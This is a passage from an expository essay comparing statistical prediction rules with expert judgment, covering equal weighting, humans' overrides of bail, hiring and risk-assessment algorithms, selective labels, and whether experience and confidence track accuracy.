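Fitted weights pick up chance patterns as well as real ones. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues found in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) that the problem was already well described in 1951. That year, Edward Cureton wrote that regression "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends" and predicted that equal weights would probably do better in a second sample.

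Suppose that the four cues with validities of 0.3 and intercorrelations of 0.2 are truly equally important. The correct weight for each is then about 0.19. If a researcher estimates the weights from 40 past cases, the standard error is about 0.16, so each cue has roughly one chance in nine of getting a negative weight, which would count a good sign as a bad one. With 400 cases the standard error is below 0.05, and this mistake almost never happens. Equal weights have no sampling error because nobody estimates them from the data. They may be wrong, but their error doesn't change from sample to sample. A few extreme cases can also pull fitted weights far from their correct values, but they don't affect equal weights.

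Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before expecting fitted weights to do better than equal ones on new cases. The exact number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the cues are related. His examples mostly agree. The study of psychosis and neurosis had 861 patients for 11 cues, or 78 per cue, and fitted weights were clearly better. The Illinois study had only nine students per cue, and equal weights were slightly better. The Oregon faculty ratings fit less well. Half of the 111 students, divided by three cues, is about 18 per cue, so fitted weights should have done roughly as well as equal ones, but their validity was 0.38, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. This is one more reason to suspect that luck affected the Oregon result.

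### What equal weights require

Dawes and Corrigan summed up the method as "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." Knowing which variables to look at is harder and usually takes an expert. Dawes compares it to chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which moves are worth considering. The pathologists in Einhorn's study also had this kind of skill.

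Someone must also know the direction of each cue, meaning whether a higher value predicts a higher or lower outcome. Wainer advises leaving out any cue whose direction is unclear. Some cues have no single direction. If both very low and very high body weight are dangerous, raw weight is useless in a sum, but the distance from a healthy weight can be used instead. Dawes requires a higher value of each cue to predict a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues. For example, a patient with a higher score on the schizophrenia scale should be more likely to be psychotic regardless of the other scores.

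The cues also should not be negatively correlated. When two cues have a correlation of −0.5, the rules 2*X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y* agree much less, with a correlation of only 0.50. At −0.8 the two rules are uncorrelated, so a wrong choice of weights could produce a worthless rule. Selection can create a negative correlation between cues. If a graduate school accepts low test scores only from applicants with excellent grades, and low grades only from applicants with excellent scores, grades and scores will be negatively correlated among its students, even if they are positively correlated among all applicants.

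### Curves and combinations

A weighted sum can predict well even when facts interact, although experts often object that it cannot represent those interactions. Yntema and Torgerson calculated the values of their ellipses by multiplying pairs of features, yet an equally weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. Both the sum and the true value go up when any feature goes up, which is enough for the sum to rank most ellipses correctly.

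Measurement error also favors simple sums. Suppose a student will succeed only if both ability and motivation exceed some threshold. With perfect measurements, the best boundary between predicted success and failure would have a sharp corner where the two thresholds meet. With noisy measurements, a student who scores just above a threshold may actually be just below it. Dawes found that the corner becomes more rounded as the noise increases, until the best boundary is nearly a straight line.

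*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that noise weakens the complicated parts of a trait's effect faster than the simple ones when the trait and its noisy measure follow a joint normal distribution. If their correlation is 0.7, the linear part of the effect keeps 0.7 of its size when the measure is used in place of the trait. The quadratic part keeps 0.7², or 0.49, and the cubic part keeps 0.34. But noise cannot make a curved effect linear, so a purely quadratic effect stays quadratic but gets weaker.

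Comparative studies fit this account. In Grove and Meehl's collection, rules that allowed cues to interact did better than those that did not, but most of the difference came from Goldberg's study. Without it, the advantage was about two percentage points in the hit rate. Even when cues interact strongly, the expert does not necessarily have an advantage. Grove and Meehl imagine a supermarket that computes the bill with a formula involving logarithms and the product of two prices, which would give customers even more reason to want a machine to do it.

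### When fitted weights are better

The strongest claims for equal weights go too far. Wainer held that unequal weights are worth using only in "a very rare situation", even with a large sample. But Einhorn and Hogarth, writing in 1975, did not support equal weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. According to de Rooij and colleagues, Pruzek and Frederick argued in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited circumstances.

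Across the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, weighted linear formulas such as regression gave the best results, and "unweighted sums of raw scores" did not seem to work as well. This is weaker evidence against equal weights than it appears, because adding raw scores gives the most influence to whichever cue has the widest spread, which standardizing prevents. The studies that used simple sums may also have involved harder predictions or poorer cues. Still, Grove and Meehl expect fitted weights to do better in general, "though not necessarily by very much". In the study of psychosis and neurosis, which had plenty of cases, the gap between 0.34 and 0.46 was substantial.

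Much of that gap came from including the wrong cues. The validity of 0.34 is for an equally weighted sum of all 11 MMPI scales, while Goldberg's equally weighted sum of five scales reached 0.44. But Goldberg had chosen the five scales partly by testing a very large number of formulas against the patients' diagnoses. With enough data, choosing the right cues can improve predictions more than fine-tuning their weights, but it requires outcome data or a very good expert.

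Equal weights have a clearer advantage when a rule is used in a new place. Suppose the best rule in one clinic is 2*X* + *Y* and in another *X* + 2*Y*, with uncorrelated cues. Weights fitted perfectly in the first clinic would achieve 80 percent of the possible validity in the second, while equal weights would achieve 95 percent in both. Grove and Meehl therefore expect an unweighted sum to do better than weights taken from another population when the best weights in the two populations differ considerably.

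Statisticians can also combine the two approaches by starting from equal weights and departing from them only as far as the data justify. Standard methods for small samples shrink all weights toward zero, so with a strong enough penalty the rule ignores every cue. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) reports that under strong penalties such a method falls to chance performance, while a method that shrinks toward equal weights becomes an equally weighted sum and stays accurate. De Rooij and colleagues also reduced prediction error by shrinking toward equal weights, using a questionnaire with nine scales on how people regulate their emotions. They tested this on only one data set, but the approach makes sense wherever the cues have known directions and outcome data are scarce.

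Complex rules face a similar problem when conditions change. Lin and colleagues compare a linear model, which has learned only a straight-line pattern, with a flexible model that has also learned a curved one. Suppose the straight line stays the same in a new hospital, but the curved pattern shrinks to a fraction *a* of its old size. The flexible model's error is then 1 − *a* times the old curve, and the linear model's error is *a* times the old curve. The flexible model therefore predicts better only if more than half of the curve carries over. Testing on patients from the original hospital cannot reveal how much will carry over, because the whole curve is still present there.

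A linear model is vulnerable to changes in the linear relationship between its inputs and the outcome. If doctors begin ordering a blood test only for patients who already look very ill, a result that used to be reassuring may no longer be, and both a simple sum that includes the test and a more complex model will then be wrong.

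## Exceptions and overrides in real decisions

A rule cannot respond to a fact it does not include, and this gives experts their strongest argument for overriding it. The standard example is Meehl's moviegoer with the broken leg, whom Recht calls Professor Glotz. An actuarial table gives Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but anyone who knows his leg is broken will put the chance near zero. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which the rule omits a rare, decisive fact.

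### Why Meehl wanted exceptions scored

Grove and Meehl argue that such facts matter even though each is rare. A wrong forecast matters to the patient it concerns, however unusual the case, and many different rare facts can together affect a large group of patients. For example, if 50 such facts each occur independently in one case in 200, about 22 percent of cases will have at least one. A statistician might still never see enough cases of any one fact to estimate its effect.

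Meehl still wanted claims of exception counted and scored, because most of them are much weaker than the broken-leg case. Grove and Meehl point out that anyone can see the cast, and that a man immobilized in a hip cast almost certainly won't go out to the movies. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner has matured could be wrong both about the prisoner and about whether that kind of maturity prevents crime.

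Overturning a strong forecast also takes strong evidence. If Glotz has a 90 percent chance of going to a movie, the odds that he will stay home are 1 to 9. A new fact makes staying home more likely than going out only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays home as on the Fridays he goes out. A hip cast easily meets this test. But if a clinician notices that Glotz looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often on the Fridays he stays home, the odds rise only to 2 to 9. The chance of a movie is still 82 percent, so a clinician who predicts a night at home whenever Glotz looks tired will be wrong 82 percent of the time.

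### Good exceptions hidden among bad ones

Grove and Meehl argue that the comparative studies already show how experts' exceptions turn out. When an expert and a rule both make yes-or-no predictions, they have the same hit rate wherever they agree, so any gap comes from the cases where they disagree. If they disagree in a share *d* of cases, and the expert is right in a share *h* of those, then

expert's hit rate − rule's hit rate = *d*(2*h* − 1)

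If an expert and a statistical rule disagree in 20 cases out of 100 and the expert is right in 8 of the 20, the expert's overall accuracy is four percentage points lower than the rule's. An expert who was right in most disagreements would be more accurate than the rule overall. Experts rarely are, so Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' exceptions to the rule tend to be wrong. This is a little too strong, because the two methods were almost equally accurate in about half of the 136 studies, and when their accuracy is exactly equal, the expert is right in half of the disagreements.

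The formula also mixes two kinds of disagreement. Sometimes a clinician deliberately overrides the rule because of a special fact. Perhaps more often, the clinician has only weighted the ordinary facts worse than the rule does, or inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that this second kind of disagreement could mask good results from deliberate overrides.

Suppose a clinician disagrees with a rule's yes-or-no prediction in 200 of 1,000 cases. In 30 of them the clinician makes a deliberate exception and is right 24 times. In the other 170 the clinician weighs the same facts differently and is right 68 times. Overall, the clinician makes 16 fewer correct predictions than the rule. If a supervisor banned only the deliberate exceptions, the clinician would make 34 fewer correct predictions than the rule. But if the clinician followed the rule everywhere except in those 30 cases, the clinician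 would make 18 more.

For this reason Grove and Meehl advise clinicians to start from the rule and depart from it only when the exception is very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that tested whether deliberate exceptions help. Since then, courts and companies have begun to show people a rule's recommendation and record whether they follow it. Decisions to set the recommendation aside are called overrides.

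### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records of real decisions have the same gap as the parole studies, which could not cover prisoners whom the board refused to release. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial. An algorithm would also release 80, but ten of them are people the judge jailed. Researchers can check whether all of the judge's 80 came to court, but only 70 of the algorithm's, because the other ten were in jail. If 12 of the 70 missed a court date, the algorithm's failure rate could be anything from 15 percent, if the other ten would all have come to court, to 27.5 percent, if none would have.

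Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve. The problem also affects hiring, since a firm never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a partial solution. Lenient and strict judges then receive similar defendants, so researchers can use the additional people lenient judges release to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used random assignment, along with other methods, to compare bail judges with a machine-learning model. In one simulation, following the model cut either crime by up to 24.7 percent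 without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Violent crime fell as well, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

These figures are upper estimates from a simulation in which the model replaces the judges' decisions. They suggest that judges predict poorly by themselves, but they do not show whether a judge who has seen a good prediction can improve on it.

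### Bail judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who did see a prediction, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and gives each defendant one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest new-arrest score and release for everyone else. The judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to jail.

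A judge may override the algorithm just because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To remove this effect, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 85 percent of defendants with an algorithm that released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. They measured success by the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, which they call misconduct. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

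To deal with selective labels, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They fitted a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate misconduct if the court had released everybody. They then repeated this for defendants below each of several risk scores. The method assumes that the line stays straight at release rates where there are few judges or none. Without some use of random assignment, though, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what is assumed about jailed defendants.

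The fitted lines give an estimate of 90 percent. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. The result was similar when Angelova and colleagues extrapolated less, looked only at new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This finding is much less certain. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13.2 of those (15.9 percent) committed misconduct. The fitted line implies that 14.7 would have done so if the court had released all 100. The 17 jailed defendants would therefore have added only 1.5, a rate of about 9 percent, so the judges seem to have jailed safer people than they released. But the 14.7 has a standard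 error of 1, which makes the standard error of the jailed defendants' rate about 6 percentage points. The jailed defendants could easily have been as risky as the people the judges released.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that the other 10 percent of judges improved on the algorithm. That estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. This shows that judges differ in skill, but it does not prove that the best of them beat the algorithm.

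The study then compares "high-skill" and "low-skill" judges, but its high-skill group is broader than the name suggests. It includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90 percent, even a judge at 80 percent.

The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues built a model of the judges' decisions from the facts the algorithm uses, much as Goldberg had modeled psychologists. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they were probably using other facts that helped. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had.

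A survey of the judges gives some idea of what those other facts were. When deciding whether to require money bail, high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail other defendants with low risk scores, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

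### Managers who override a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call center work. The companies had adopted an online test that rates applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and could hire whomever they preferred. Job tenure was the main measure of success, because half of the jobs that had ended lasted no more than 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

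The test itself was useful. The companies introduced it at different places at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer than people hired without it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The rate averaged 22 percent and varied widely among the 445 managers. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time than those hired by a manager with an average rate at the same location. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed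 longer. The test lengthened tenure by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at locations one standard deviation above it.

This comparison does not require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, but it assumes that managers at the same location chose from equally good applicants. The data also do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The pattern remained when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely.

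The company hired some passed-over applicants in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, greens stayed 14 percent longer and yellows 12 percent longer. These figures may make the hiring test look somewhat better than it is, because they include only the passed-over applicants whom a manager eventually chose, and those applicants may have been better than the ones who never got a job.

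Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so faster work does not justify the shorter stays. The companies recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the people hired. In that group, the estimated effect of exceptions on output is slightly negative and close enough to zero to rule out any sizable benefit.

Some of the exceptions may still have been good decisions. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so a manager's first few exceptions could be good and the later ones bad. Hoffman and colleagues also doubt that the result extends to all jobs. The managers in their data did not supervise the people they hired, and the work was simple and solitary. They cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals picked up valuable information that was missing from the applicants' CVs and other numerical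 measures.

### Raising offenders' risk levels

Prison and probation staff also override risk tools, mostly to raise an offender's risk level. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covers a tool that staff in Ontario use to sort offenders into risk levels. Staff changed the level in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those changes were increases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

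The AUC fell because staff often raised the levels of people who did not go on to reoffend. Caution alone would not have lowered it, since moving everybody up one level would have kept the ranking of offenders the same. Some of the increases may still have been correct, because closer supervision can prevent a predicted crime, which is what Burgess wanted parole officers to do.

The heavy tilt toward higher risk suggests that staff fear underrating an offender's risk more than overrating it. If an offender they rated low risk commits a serious crime, people will ask why, but when they wrongly rate an offender high risk, there is no crime to reveal the mistake. The bail judges showed no such tilt. Per 100 cases, they jailed about ten people whom the algorithm would have released and released about nine whom it would have jailed.

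### How recommendations change decisions

Recommendations influence people's decisions even when people are free to ignore them. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, because a release that the algorithm supported may be easier to defend.

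Some overrides may have more to do with blame than with prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants, then soon returned to their usual practice. Public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often, but misconduct changed little.

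An accurate tool may not improve decisions if people can override it. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements*, reviewed 22 studies of what happened when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools, covering more than 1.4 million people. The odds of detention or another restrictive placement fell by 37 percent and the odds of reoffending by 15 percent. If both rates had started at 30 percent, restrictive placements would fall to about 21 percent and reoffending to about 27 percent. But neither result was statistically significant without the studies at high risk of bias. The evidence that tools improve decisions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they predict better than people do.

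Angelova and colleagues summarize a few more results from medicine. In 2021, Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. By contrast, Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. They may know when a guideline does not fit, but the result does not establish this, since doctors may also be overconfident about their own care. In a 2023 study, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions, and on average the radiologists did not make more correct decisions unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

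### Combining the expert and the rule by formula

An override gives the expert's opinion full weight in the cases the expert picks and none in the rest. An alternative is to have the expert rate every case and put the rating into the formula as one more cue. Suppose a rule has a validity of 0.45, an expert has a validity of 0.30, and their predictions have a correlation of 0.40. The best weighted sum of the two has a validity of

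√[(0.45² + 0.30² − 2 × 0.45 × 0.30 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²)] ≈ 0.47

Adding the expert's judgment to the rule improves accuracy slightly here, even though the expert alone is much less accurate than the rule. The gain depends on giving the rule nearly three times as much weight as the expert. Averaging the two standardized predictions equally would give 0.45, no better than the rule alone.

An expert can add more to a rule's prediction when the expert's information differs more from the rule's. In this example, the expert's rating helps only if its validity is above 0.18, which is the rule's validity (0.45) times the correlation between the two predictions (0.40). If that correlation were two thirds, the threshold would rise to 0.30 and the expert would add nothing. A doctor who has examined a patient is therefore more likely to add something than a committee that reads the same file the rule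 uses.

A formula with fixed weights would still handle a real broken leg badly. If the expert rates Glotz's chance of going to a movie at zero, the weighted sum will move only part of the way to zero. An organization could follow the formula in ordinary disagreements and allow overrides for a few kinds of facts that anyone can verify.

### Who should be allowed to override

In bail, hiring and the rating of offenders, overrides made predictions less accurate on average. The best evidence that anyone benefits from the freedom to override comes from the minority of bail judges who seemed to use relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. Grove and Meehl argue that if only one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, a clinician needs a record of results before claiming to be one of them. They were answering clinicians who felt sure they were among the exceptions, and a judge who reads the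 bail result may feel the same.

Building such a record takes a long time. The average judge in the bail study released about 500 defendants in nearly three and a half years. With that many defendants, the standard error of a judge's misconduct rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Reliably detecting a judge who was two points better than the algorithm would take at least 1,300 released defendants, or about nine years at the same pace.

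Employers and courts could instead limit how many exceptions each person may make, which would encourage people to save them for the clearest cases. Hoffman and colleagues mention such caps but warn that restricting managers could demoralize them and would waste the knowledge of good managers. Recht adds that professionals who defer to software too much can lose their expertise, which would make them less able to notice a real exception.

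A court could also learn faster by asking judges to record a reason for each override and pooling the results by reason. Sixty judges who each cite a defendant's mental illness a few times a year would produce hundreds of cases within a few years. If those defendants were riskier or safer than their scores indicated, the court could add mental illness to the rule as a factor.

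## When experience and confidence track accuracy

People who rely on experts can seldom wait years for a record of results, so they go by how long experts have practiced and how sure they seem. Dawes (1989), in *Experience and validity of clinical judgment*, observed that mental health experts often cite their "years of experience" to justify their predictions, and that this is common in legal settings. The value of that experience depends on the field. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

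### Regularity and practice

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known account of when experience and confidence track accuracy. Its two authors, both psychologists, had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had mostly studied people whose intuition works, such as firefighters. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation calls up a stored memory that supplies the answer, much as a child recognizes a dog without being able to explain how.

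Recognition of this kind requires a regular environment, where cues have stable relationships with what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein call a regular environment one of "high validity". Validity in this sense is a property of the task, close to Re in the lens model, and not the accuracy of any one person's predictions.

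A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets pay off more often over time, so practice helps. Practice doesn't help in the same way with picking individual stocks, because if public information could predict a stock's rise, the price would already reflect it.

Klein's best-known evidence is a 1986 study of fire commanders. Most considered only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two. Drawing on more than a decade of experience, a commander recognized the type of fire, thought of a plan, and imagined carrying it out. If this revealed a problem, the commander changed the plan or turned to the next most plausible one.

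In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The interviewers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

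The nurses had clearly learned something real, but the study does not show that they would outperform a rule that used the same cues. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and compare them with less skilled people, not with a formula. Kahneman and Klein accept that experienced clinicians can predict better than novices and still do worse than a linear model. They expect rules to do better than people when cues are weak, because people have trouble detecting such cues and using them consistently. They also expect rules to do better when cues are nearly perfect, as for automated airport trains, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

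### Where confidence comes from

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt he had come to know each candidate and could foresee how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling was just as strong with later candidates. Kahneman called this unjustified confidence, which often comes with clinical judgment, the "illusion of validity".

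Confidence often depends more on how well the facts fit together than on how good they are. Overlapping cues tend to agree, so someone reading a file full of them would probably feel more confident, even though their sum predicts less well than the sum of equally valid cues that overlap less.

People can also answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a graduating student who read fluently at age four, and ask for her grade average. Most people think of an average about as impressive as her early reading. If her reading was two standard deviations above the mean, and early reading has a correlation of 0.3 with later grades, the best guess for her grade average would be only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. The intuitive answer comes to mind as easily as a skilled one would, so people can't tell the two apart by how they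 feel.

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp tested how confidence changes as a judge learns more about a case. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man, in four parts. The first part briefly introduced him as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant, and the others told the story of his life. After each part, the participants answered the same 25 questions about Kidd and stated how likely they were to be right. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

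| After reading | Answers correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 26% | 33% |
| Part 2 | 23% | 39% |
| Part 3 | 28% | 46% |
| Part 4 | 28% | 53% |

The extra reading raised confidence by 20 percentage points and accuracy by about two points. Oskamp used only one patient, and the questions may have been unusually hard to answer from the file, so the low accuracy might not hold for other cases. But hard questions would not explain why the participants grew so much more confident.

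More confident clinicians tend to be slightly more accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. If clinicians are right 60 percent of the time overall and half of them feel confident, this correlation means the confident half are right about 67 percent of the time and the others about 53 percent. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because journals seem to have favored small studies with weak or negative results.

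The correlation between confidence and accuracy that Miller and colleagues report shows that a confident clinician is somewhat more likely to be right than an unsure one. They conclude that confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed, but a correlation cannot establish this because it does not measure calibration. Clinicians who say they are 90 percent sure may not be right 90 percent of the time.

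### What years of practice add

Clinicians tend to believe that experience makes them more accurate, but researchers have generally concluded that it does not. Howard Garb reviewed more than 1,000 studies of clinical judgment in a 1998 book. An article in Psychotherapy Bulletin cites his work among the evidence that therapists reputed to be experts make no more accurate decisions than others. Grove's team also found that experience made little difference to how accurate experts were compared with rules.

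*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that clinicians with more education or clinical experience were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen inexperienced one about 53 times in 100. Studies of another 6,685 clinicians, from 1997 to 2010, found a similar difference of 0.16 standard deviations.

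Spengler and colleagues describe the benefit of experience as an increase in accuracy of almost 13 percent, which sounds more impressive than an effect size of 0.12. They probably got this figure by using a convention that converts an effect of 0.12 into success rates of 47 and 53 percent, since 53 is about 13 percent more than 47. The same project had also reported a 13 percent advantage for statistical methods over clinical judgment. If that figure comes from the same conversion, the average benefit of experience is about as large as the average benefit of a formula.

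Most of these studies compared people who already had some training, so they could have missed what people learn at the very beginning. A 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot, and the experienced group was more accurate by 1.71 standard deviations. With a difference that large, an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one about 89 times in 100. This was one of the largest effects in the collection, so it is hardly typical. But AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports a similar pattern in a study of emergency physicians. Those with more than a year and a half of experience were less likely to make an error, and age made no difference.

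*Systematic review*, a survey of research on physicians' years in practice, concluded that physicians who have practiced longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. Only 2 percent of the studies it covered found that performance improved with years in practice on every outcome measured. But physicians who have practiced longest also trained longest ago, so outdated training could hide a benefit of experience. Quality of care also includes much besides accurate judgment.

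CONCEPT Professional Training's *Clinical Experience May Affect The Predictive Validity of the PCL-R* summarizes a study by Boccaccini and colleagues of psychopathy ratings for 80 sexual offenders. Licensed clinicians' ratings predicted later offending better than those of trained graduate students. However, the clinicians had also interviewed the offenders, while the students had read only the files, so the interviews may explain the difference rather than the clinicians' experience.

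### An experiment on feedback

Years of practice may add little because so many experts never find out how their cases ended. The physician Gurpreet Dhaliwal gives himself as an example in an article discussed on CLOSLER, a website for clinicians. After 19 years without systematic feedback, he expects he would predict heart disease less accurately than a younger doctor who had followed up every suspected heart attack for three years. This is only his guess, but experiments on predicting crime have tested the effect of feedback directly.

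In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the predictions of 400 untrained volunteers with those of COMPAS. The volunteers were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A simple linear rule that used only two facts also did nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 available. If two facts contain most of the useful information, an attentive amateur has a good chance of predicting about as accurately as COMPAS.

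Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people, randomly assigning them to receive feedback after each prediction or none. They used Dressel and Farid's cases and also had people predict arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. The last column of the table is for a rule they fitted to other defendants' outcomes.

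| Prediction | Share arrested | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| Arrest for violence | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference for arrests of any kind, so it cannot explain most of Dressel and Farid's result. It did make a large difference for violent crime. People without feedback were right only 60 percent of the time, so they must have predicted a violent arrest for at least 29 percent of defendants, even though the instructions repeatedly gave the true rate of 11 percent. Feedback corrected much of this error, but the people who received it were still less accurate than if they had predicted no violent arrests at all, which would have been right 89 percent of the time.

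Lin and colleagues also varied how much information the volunteers received about each offender. The data came from a revised version of the Level of Service Inventory, the risk tool that Ontario's staff often override. Some volunteers saw only the offender's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age and sex plus a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. The volunteers predicted about equally well in both conditions, but a fitted rule ranked offenders better when it had the additional facts.

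In one group of probationers, 9 percent returned to prison. Volunteers who had the fuller descriptions but no feedback placed 58 percent of those who returned in the riskier half of the group, compared with 50 percent by chance. The risk tool placed 74 percent there, and the fitted rule 80 percent.

According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that actuarial tools are no more accurate than lay people. Lin and colleagues' results indicate that this argument holds only when a few simple facts are enough to make the prediction and about half of the people reoffend. The article on testimony also describes a common but mistaken belief that people who have recently been violent will probably be violent again. The volunteers' overestimates for violent crime are consistent with that belief.

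However, the rule for the COMPAS cases was fitted to data on 6,214 other defendants, while each volunteer in the experiment saw at most 50 outcomes. A professional who had received feedback on thousands of cases might do much better. Few judges receive such feedback, because they may never hear what happened to the people they sentenced or released on bail. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts record judges' risk estimates and report the actual rates back to them. They expect this to correct exaggerated estimates, but think it may be harder to improve how judges rank defendants by risk.

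### Outcomes that come late, or never

A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning finds out 365 times a year whether it rained, and can check whether rain fell on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, which may be partly because hail is much rarer and they get less practice predicting it.

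Political experts wait far longer to learn whether their forecasts were right. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study followed experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced people were no more accurate about political events than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex to predict. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

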